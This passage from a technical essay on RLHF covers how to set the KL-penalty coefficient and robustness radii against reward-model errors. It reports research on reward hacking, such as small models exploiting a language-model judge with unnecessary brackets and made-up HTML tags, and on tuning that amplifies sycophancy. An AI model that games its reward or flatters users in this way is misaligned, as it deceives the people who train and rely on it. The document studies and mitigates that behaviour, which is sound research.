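Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a 95% limit in a further decision calculation can backfire, and recommend a full probability distribution that includes whatever else is known. The limit is well above the likely value. If every frequency was equally likely beforehand, the expected frequency after a clean audit is about 1/n, a third of the limit, and another common prior halves that. Here, overestimating does little harm.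 If the true k is 0.01 and the designer assumes 0.03, the guarantee is 1.78 instead of 1.94. An underestimate does more harm, so a designer without good prior information can reasonably use the limit.

A better audit would review the actions the agent is going to take. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. Among 1,000 base actions, only about 68 belong to the top 7% by proxy score. If the audit finds no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate in that group is 3/68, or 0.44 points per action, which is exactly k/q. If the designer instead scores about 15 base actions for each one audited and sends reviewers only those in the top 7%, then 1,000 reviews that find no harm lower the limit to 0.03 points per action and raise the guaranteed value from 1.49 to 1.90. Taylor's guarantee includes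 the factor of 1/q because the selected actions themselves haven't been audited. The designer has to fix q before seeing the results, or allow for the number of values tried.

### Bias that does not shrink

So far we have assumed that the reviewers know V and make only random mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that found no harm to ask how thorough the search was and how many patients it covered. If reviewers catch half of all harmful actions, the limit on k doubles, and q rises from 0.07 to 0.12. If they can't recognize a certain kind of harm, perhaps because it appears a year later, more reviews won't reveal it.

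Pooling many raters causes a similar problem in comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that, even with infinite data, a Bradley–Terry model fit to random pairs ranks actions by their Borda count, the average probability that an action beats the alternatives. The action with the highest average value may therefore not rank first.

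Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer that it leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and gain 0.1 points when it does. The other 20% gain 5 points when it mentions the grant. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.92 points more on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The fitted model scores it 1.39 points lower, and would do so whether low-income students gained 0.5 points or 500, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. With 10,000 comparisons, the designer knows the fitted gap to within about 0.06 points. If she sets the radius from the number of comparisons, she gets a very small ambiguity set around the wrong reward.

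A lemma in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that when every rater agrees about a pair, the model ranks the pair as they do. That agreement only helps if the raters are right. For example, if they all like confident answers, they will all prefer a confident mistake.

Part of the bias can be measured. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number, so disagreement among raters widens the distribution. On data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, their method detected the conflict without being told which rating was which. Avoiding responses with wide distributions also made the reward model much less likely to favour the answers that jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a chatbot's safety training) are designed to obtain. A designer can also have experts spend an hour on a sample of cases that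 ordinary raters judged in a minute. The difference between the two sets of judgments estimates the bias of the quick ratings, except for errors the experts share, and the designer should add it to the radius as a fixed amount that doesn't fall with n.

Errors outside the base distribution persist for a different reason. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the average divergence between real and fitted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the fit is guaranteed to recover preferences only on the pairs that people compared. If the model is wrong, the fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs someone chose to compare.

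In the running example at λ = 0.25, half of the agent's actions score above 4. Fewer than one in 31,000 base actions does, so a dataset of 10,000 random pairs has a 53% chance of containing none. At λ = 0.5, half of the agent's actions score above 2, and the same dataset contains about 455 such actions. Collecting more comparisons from γ would eventually include actions that score above 4, but extremely slowly, and it would never include an action that γ rules out. Comparing actions drawn from the tuned policy is far more efficient, but the designer has to repeat it whenever the policy changes.

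### A Wasserstein radius for language-model rewards

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, May 2026) sets the radius of a Wasserstein ball around a learned proxy. The proxy is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on preference data. The ball contains distributions over reward functions, because users differ, but only the average reward affects the agent. For each prompt, the ball therefore reduces to all rewards whose absolute differences from the proxy sum to at most ε over all possible responses.

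They minimize the worst-case regret over this set, where regret is how much less value the agent's policy earns than the best policy for the same reward. In the two-supplier problem with ε = 2, the policy that maximizes the worst-case value is a coin toss, as before. The policy that minimizes the worst-case regret buys from the new supplier 75% of the time. Its regret is at most 0.75 points, compared with 1.5 for the coin toss and 1 for always buying from the new supplier. With ε below 1, the agent always buys from the new supplier. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every response correctly, minimizing worst-case regret yields at least as much true value as maximizing worst-case value. The set doesn't depend on the base distribution, and as ε grows the policy approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses, which for a language model would be random text.

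In training, the method adds a bonus to the reward of responses that score well but that the model rarely gives. Wang and colleagues propose setting ε in three steps:

1. Generate responses from the initial model for a small set of prompts, score them with the proxy and with a stronger "gold" reward model, and use the average gap between the two as the starting radius.
2. Let the radius grow during training by α for each nat of KL divergence from the initial model.
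3. Tune α and the other settings on held-out prompts, using the gold model's scores.

They justify the growth with the variational formula behind the KL penalty, with α replacing λ as the number of proxy points per nat. The formula also contains the exponential average of the error under the initial model, which they treat as a constant. But that average is the unknown allowance m(λ), which is infinite when the errors have heavy tails. In their reported runs, they omit the starting radius and use α times the measured divergence. They tried values of α from 0.5 to 10 and chose 10, the largest.

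The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with five random seeds. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold score, measured as the improvement over the initial model. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms, run here without protection against proxy errors.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL from initial model (nats) |
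|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The regret method did best, while planning for the worst-case value did worse than using no protection. Even with the regret method, the gold score rose less than 60% as much as the proxy score. When the proxy agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, the methods performed about equally well.

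These results don't show that the radius can be found without access to V, because Wang and colleagues used the gold model, which stands in for V, to choose both α and the point at which to read off each method's score. They also set the KL penalty to zero in every run, so the experiment doesn't compare their method with a well-tuned λ.

They nevertheless argue that a KL penalty is a last resort. It limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the initial model, but they would rather correct the reward, because the agent is still maximizing a faulty proxy. In a sense a KL penalty does this too, since it is equivalent to giving the agent the worst reward in a set. Neither correction adds information about which responses the proxy overrates. In their experiments, they repaired the proxy by training it on preference pairs drawn from 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, which raised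 its agreement with that model from 73.6% to 85.7%.

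## How the KL coefficient is tuned in language-model training

Researchers have been choosing λ for language models since at least 2019, mostly by trial and error. The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows its usual steps. The researchers first trained a model to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. Raters then compared pairs of summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer. Finally, the standard algorithm PPO trained the summarizer to score highly with the reward model. The imitating model is the base distribution γ, and the reward model supplies the proxy U. The training reward for a summary y is

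U(y) − λ · ln[π(y)/γ(y)],

which averages to the KL rule's objective.

According to the paper, the KL term keeps the model's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason. Its raters judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the KL term had to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. In that case λ has to account for qualities known to be missing from the proxy as well as the proxy's unknown errors.

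### Sweeps, controllers and early stopping

The simplest method is to train with several values of λ and keep the best. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, compared human ratings across a range of coefficients. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Because these ratings came from people, they measured something close to the true objective V. More often, developers choose λ to give a KL that looks sensible. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports choosing the coefficient "in an ad-hoc way" to keep the KL in a range the team considered reasonable.

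The same λ can give quite different KLs in two runs that differ only in their random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found this made runs hard to compare, so in some experiments they fixed the KL and let λ vary. After each measurement, their controller computes the relative miss,

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and then sets

new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e).

If the KL is 10% over target, the KL coefficient λ rises by 1%. If the KL is 50% over, λ rises by 2%, the maximum for one update. At that rate, λ doubles in about 35 updates. Kwa and colleagues describe adjusting λ towards a KL target as common practice, but neither a target nor a fixed λ protects against heavy-tailed errors.

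KL controllers can fail, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where PPO with a controller whose coefficient started at 0.05 gained reward for a while and then lost it because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher proxy score at a much larger KL. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for a starting coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above a KL of 20, because runs with a larger KL tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

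That last rule resembles early stopping, where the designer stops training when the KL or some quality check reaches a limit. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses quality checks to choose the KL coefficient, λ. During safety training, λ must keep the model's helpfulness score intact and the variety of its outputs roughly constant. Among the settings that passed, those that allowed more KL produced models that stayed safer after further fine-tuning, so too heavy a penalty can also reduce safety.

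None of these papers bases its choice between a KL target and a fixed λ on whether the proxy's errors grow with the spread of its scores.

### What the published numbers mean

The coefficients below look comparable, but few of them are. A dash marks a value that the source doesn't give alongside its coefficient.

| Source and task | Coefficient λ | Reward scale | Tokens per response | KL target or limit |
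|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, vivid description | set by controller | mean 0, variance 1 under γ | 24 | 6 nats |
| Same, positive sentiment | set by controller | same | 24 | 10 nats |
| Same, news summaries | 0.1 | same | up to 75 | – |
| Same, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | same | up to 75 | – |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 0.02 in most runs | zero at human demonstrations | – | a "reasonable" range |
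| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.01–0.02 rated best | – | – | – |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* | 0.05 at the start | – | – | set by controller |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | 0.2–0.4 at the start | combined style-classifier scores | – | 20 |

The first obstacle is that the effect of λ depends on the reward scale, so what matters is λ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Centring the scores, as in the book-summary work, makes runs easier to compare but doesn't change the optimal policy.

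Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards so that one point is one standard deviation, which makes it possible to convert their coefficients into assumptions about errors. As before, calculations without a named source are original. At λ = 0.1, the proxy may overrate at most one base response in 22,000 by a full point. At λ = 0.03, the limit is one in 300 trillion, and no reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons comes with evidence that its errors are that rare. If the scores were exactly normal, a fully optimized policy would end up 50 nats from γ at λ = 0.1 and 556 nats away at λ = 0.03, while a target of 10 nats corresponds to λ = 0.22. Training usually stops long before the policy is fully optimized. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the best possible ones on a task with a known reward, they found a large gap after 2 million continuations, which more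 training mostly closed. Part of the restraint that people attribute to λ therefore came from stopping training early.

The second obstacle is that the KL grows with the length of the response. A language model writes a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the penalty token by token. Ten nats over 24 tokens is 0.42 nats per token. One summarizer in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reached a KL of about 250 with summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which is more than 5 nats per token. A typical token was over 150 times as likely under that summarizer as under the original model.

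In theory, response length shouldn't matter, because the optimal policy reweights whole responses by their scores and the total KL depends only on how those scores are distributed. But when a network changes its style slightly, the change affects every token, so the total KL grows with length. A change of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 2.4 nats in a 24-token continuation and 50 nats in a 500-token answer. At λ = 0.02, the penalty on the long answer is a full point. Raising the probability of an opening phrase from 1% to 100% adds only 4.6 nats, for a penalty of 0.09 points. The penalty thus discourages broad changes of style much more than a short trick that the reward model scores highly.

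Some of the confusion may come from code that averages the per-token KL over a response instead of summing it. With averaging, a coefficient of 1 is equivalent to 0.01 per nat of total KL for a 100-token response and 0.001 for a 1,000-token one.

For these reasons, comparing training methods only at the same λ makes little sense. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its algorithm with PPO over a range of coefficients because the two may trade reward against KL differently.

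### How true value rises and falls with KL

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* showed that too light a KL penalty can make a policy's output worse. It optimized policies to different degrees against an early reward model and had raters compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse even though the reward model kept predicting improvement, and at the heaviest optimization its predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

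Human ratings are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The gold model stood in for the true value V, so they could measure it at every stage. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters, which is small today.

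With d = √KL, and with gold scores measured from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (α − β · ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. (This β is not a KL coefficient.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

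Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, α − β · ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times the peak's KL for reinforcement learning.

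In the best-of-n formula, the term βd² equals β · KL, so it is linear in the KL, like the KL penalty. The whole formula also has the same form as the guaranteed value for sub-gamma errors, with α = √2 · (1 − σ) and β = c. For a proxy whose scores are normal with standard deviation 1, the λ that stops optimization at the peak is √2 · β/α. With α = 0.71 and β = 0.25, this gives λ = 0.5. Setting λ equal to β, at 0.25, would let the policy move past the peak to the point where the gain has fallen to zero. The loss in the reinforcement-learning formula, βd · ln d, grows more slowly than the KL, so no constant KL coefficient matches it.

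The curve is simpler before over-optimization sets in. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to √KL through most of training. This is expected for small changes in a policy, because the score changes in proportion to the change and the KL in proportion to the square of the change. The paper suggests that the straight line of reward against √KL might be an upper limit on reward at a given KL. This is true in the running example, where no policy with a divergence of KL nats can score more than √(2 · KL).

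When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient λ, the gold score at a given KL didn't change. A heavier penalty made the gold score settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at each KL, so the extra proxy score was all error. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from the last policy, which slows the growth of KL even when λ is zero.

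Two other findings in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" matter for λ. Larger policies gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL, so a KL limit might carry over from a small model to a larger one. It doesn't carry over between methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either score.

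The design leaves out labeling error, because gold labels always match the gold score, whereas human labels can be wrong about what the designer wants. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the fine-tuned model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspect that raters were checking for copying because it was quick. Choosing a different point on the KL curve does not correct for this kind of error.

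### Repairing the proxy during training

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the effect of retraining the reward model k times during training, on fresh samples from the current policy. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the gold score becomes d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k). The peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. They expect this to stop holding beyond some k, but the result suggests that new labels help more than a better λ.

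*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports this with a gold-model experiment. Tuning λ raised PPO's gold score. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed, with λ left at a default of 0.05, gave a higher best gold score and a higher score at each KL than PPO with tuned λ.

Another repair is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Taking the lowest of five scores is a maxmin choice over an ambiguity set with five members. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, with half the variance common to all of them. Averaging five models lowers the standard deviation to 0.46, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.42. Reward models trained on the same comparisons pick up the same biases from the raters, so the shared error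 may be large. Wang and colleagues also note that such repairs need extra data, models or stages of training.

### The covariance that marks the peak

A fitted curve needs many runs. A simpler test uses only the outputs of the current policy. Write b for 1/λ, so the KL rule's policy is π_b(a) = γ(a) · exp(b · U(a))/Z, and its average true value is

E_b[V] = Σₐ γ(a) · V(a) · exp(b · U(a)) / Z.

Differentiating the sum with respect to b multiplies each term by U(a), and differentiating Z does the same to its terms. The quotient rule then gives, when the averages are finite,

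dE_b[V]/db = E_b[V · U] − E_b[V] · E_b[U] = Cov_b(V, U).

As the KL penalty gets lighter, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and the proxy, measured on the tuned policy's responses. Any peak in true value at an intermediate penalty occurs where this covariance is zero. At that point, responses with higher proxy scores are no longer better on average than responses with lower ones.

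Putting U in place of V gives the variance of U, so the average proxy score never falls. The KL grows at the rate b · Var_b(U). Dividing one rate by the other, an extra nat buys λ points of proxy score and

λ · Cov_b(V, U)/Var_b(U)

points of true value. The fraction is the slope of a straight-line fit of V on U among the tuned policy's actions.

In this version of the running example, the proxy is good in the ordinary range and misleading at the top. An action that scores U has an average true value of U − U²/4, which rises until U = 2 and then falls. The correlation between proxy score and true value under γ can be as high as 0.94.

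| λ | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 1.1 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.50 | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 4.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The true gain here equals √2 · d − d²/2, which is the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues with α = √2 and β = ½.

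*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a related formula that needs only the base distribution γ. Tuning changes the average of any behaviour g by Cov_γ(g, exp(U/λ))/Z, which is close to Cov_γ(g, U)/λ when λ is large. The paper applies this to sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false belief. If the base model agrees 20% of the time and the proxy scores agreeing answers one point higher, agreement rises to 40% at λ = 1 and 65% at λ = 0.5. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises to 7% at λ = 0.5. The paper also shows that tuning can first reduce agreement and then increase it as λ falls, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average of exp(U/λ). The covariance measured on the base model therefore predicts how behaviour changes early in training, but it can't be used to decide when to stop.

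Older results already contain a rough version of the test. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward models agreed with raters on 62% of comparisons between two summaries by the tuned models, which suggests the covariance was still positive. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the imitating model's summaries but only about 50% of the time on the tuned model's. That is no better than chance, so optimizing ROUGE further at that point would have gained nothing.

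### Locating the peak with a few labels

The covariance test takes little work. At each trial λ, the designer samples responses from the tuned policy, has careful reviewers score them for true value, and computes the covariance between those scores and the proxy. If the covariance is positive, λ can be lowered, and if it is negative, λ is already too low.

Suppose that, in the example above, reviewers' scores for responses with the same proxy score have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 labelled responses near the peak, the covariance has a standard error of about 0.06. The covariance falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in 1/λ, so the 95% interval for the best λ is about 0.44 to 0.57. Choosing a λ at either end loses less than 2% of the gain, because the gain curve is flat near its peak. With 100 responses, the interval widens to about 0.40 to 0.67, and the loss at either end is about 6%.

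Labelling one sample from γ and reweighting it by exp(U/λ) for each λ works only for policies close to γ. In the running example, 1,000 labelled base responses carry as much information about the policy at λ = 1 as 368 fresh responses from that policy, but only as much as 18 at λ = 0.5.

The test finds the best average but gives no worst-case guarantee. An exploit that the tuned policy uses in 0.5% of its responses has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 400. If reviewers miss the same flaws as the proxy, the covariance stays positive even as true value falls.

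Khalaf and colleagues apply the same idea to best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the winner's curse, the auction bidder's version of the optimizer's curse, which gets worse as the agent draws more samples. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works in three steps:

1. Score a set of responses with both the proxy and a trusted judge, such as a larger reward model.
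2. Replace each proxy score by its rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.
3. Solve numerically for the n at which the average true value stops rising.

The equation in the third step is a covariance condition too. Under best-of-n, true value peaks where its covariance with ln u is zero.

The best n in best-of-n sampling depends on the proxy's failures. Suppose a response's true value equals its proxy rank, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% by proxy are worthless exploits. The average true value is then 0.45 for one sample, 0.62 for best-of-4, and 0.39 for best-of-16. If only the top 1% are exploits, the best n is 9 or 10. In general, it is close to 1/√p, where p is the share of exploits. The rule from Everitt and colleagues for corrupted states contains the same square root.

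HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true value either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the best-scoring millionth of responses is worth 0, the rest of the top 0.1% is worth 1, the rest of the top 10% is worth 0 and everything else is worth 1. The average then falls from 0.90 at n = 1 to 0.07 at n = 30, rises to 0.95 at n = 3,000 and falls close to zero by n = 10 million. The average has a single peak if true value rises with proxy rank and then falls, which seems a reasonable guess for many reward models. A designer can check by computing the average at several values of n instead of relying on the single root HedgeTune finds.

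In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top-scoring ones. They compared plain best-of-n with a softened version, which picks among the samples with probabilities that rise with their scores. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, the softened version earned about 10% more true reward from roughly n = 50 upwards. They also trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a gold model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Tuned settings avoided the collapse in gold reward wherever one occurred, and when a proxy always conflicted with the gold model, the best choice was the reference model. But the gold model had scored all 12,600 responses to each prompt, so the experiments don't show how few gold scores are enough for tuning.

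Best-of-Poisson, their other proposal, could reduce the number of training runs. It draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When the proxy scores are ranks, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the KL-rule policy's at the same average score. A designer could look for the peak by sampling, then train only at the corresponding λ. However, ranks discard the size of score differences, and real training uses KL less efficiently than sampling does, so the peak in training may differ from the one found by sampling.

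### Training without a KL term

Models increasingly train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for such tasks because it slows learning and may not improve the result. The Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

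Setting λ to zero also assumes that the proxy never overrates a response, though it may underrate one by any amount. As λ shrinks to zero, the condition E_γ[exp(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1 admits only errors that are zero or negative on every response γ can produce. The assumption is close to true of a good answer checker, which sometimes rejects a correct answer in an odd format but rarely accepts a wrong one. It is much less plausible for a language model that acts as judge.

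Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the judge runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems solved, with their own method in the last column.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
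|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks the answer | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program checks the answer | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model judges | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judges | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the small model scored 8 percentage points lower with the KL penalty, and the penalty did not help the larger model. When a judge graded the answers, the larger model lost most of its abilities if trained without the penalty, because it learned tricks that earned high marks. In the small-model runs, these tricks included adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

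Even a checkable reward can be a poor proxy. The GSM8K reward gave points for format as well as correctness, and without regularization the small model concentrated on format. On MATH, a harder benchmark, an unregularized model kept improving on the easiest fifth of questions after step 250 but mostly got worse on the harder ones. The checker graded every answer correctly, but the designer presumably wanted hard problems to count for more than they did in the average score.

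### Gradient regularization and reference resets

Gradient regularization penalizes the squared length of the training gradient, the vector that shows how the average proxy score would change with each of the network's parameters. At each update the algorithm computes this gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes it again. It uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions, where small parameter changes hardly affect the score. The second computation raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

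The argument for it assumes that nearly identical responses have nearly the same true value. If the proxy gives them very different scores, at least one score is wrong. A sharp peak in the proxy is therefore likely to be an error, and a policy that settles in a flat region should mostly avoid such errors. The proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and language models meet neither condition. In the experiments, though, the gradient grew just as a model began to exploit its judge.

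The method also did well with learned reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and later judged how often each model beat a reference answer:

| Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

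All of these runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty improved on no penalty by more than early stopping can explain. Gao and colleagues saw no such extra benefit, possibly because they used PPO, which already limits how far each update can move the policy, while the simplified form of GRPO in the newer study doesn't.

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If training reached the optimum each time, the policy after i rounds would be γ(a) · exp(i · U(a)/λ)/Z, the same as from a single run with λ/i. In theory, using resets therefore means assuming the same set of errors as using a lighter penalty. However, resets did better than any fixed λ that Ackermann and colleagues tried on Reddit summaries with a model of about 1 billion parameters. That model beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with an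 ordinary tuned penalty. The advantage must come from the training path, which a theory of optimal policies doesn't cover. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to long training between resets, during which the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's outputs.

The KL penalty and gradient regularization protect against different kinds of error. The KL penalty covers errors on responses that γ rarely gives, whether the proxy's peak there is sharp or flat. Gradient regularization covers sharp errors anywhere, however far the policy has moved. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, the proxy's error is broad and smooth, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could steer a model towards a flat region that is wrong. They chose its strength by grid search, as they did for λ.
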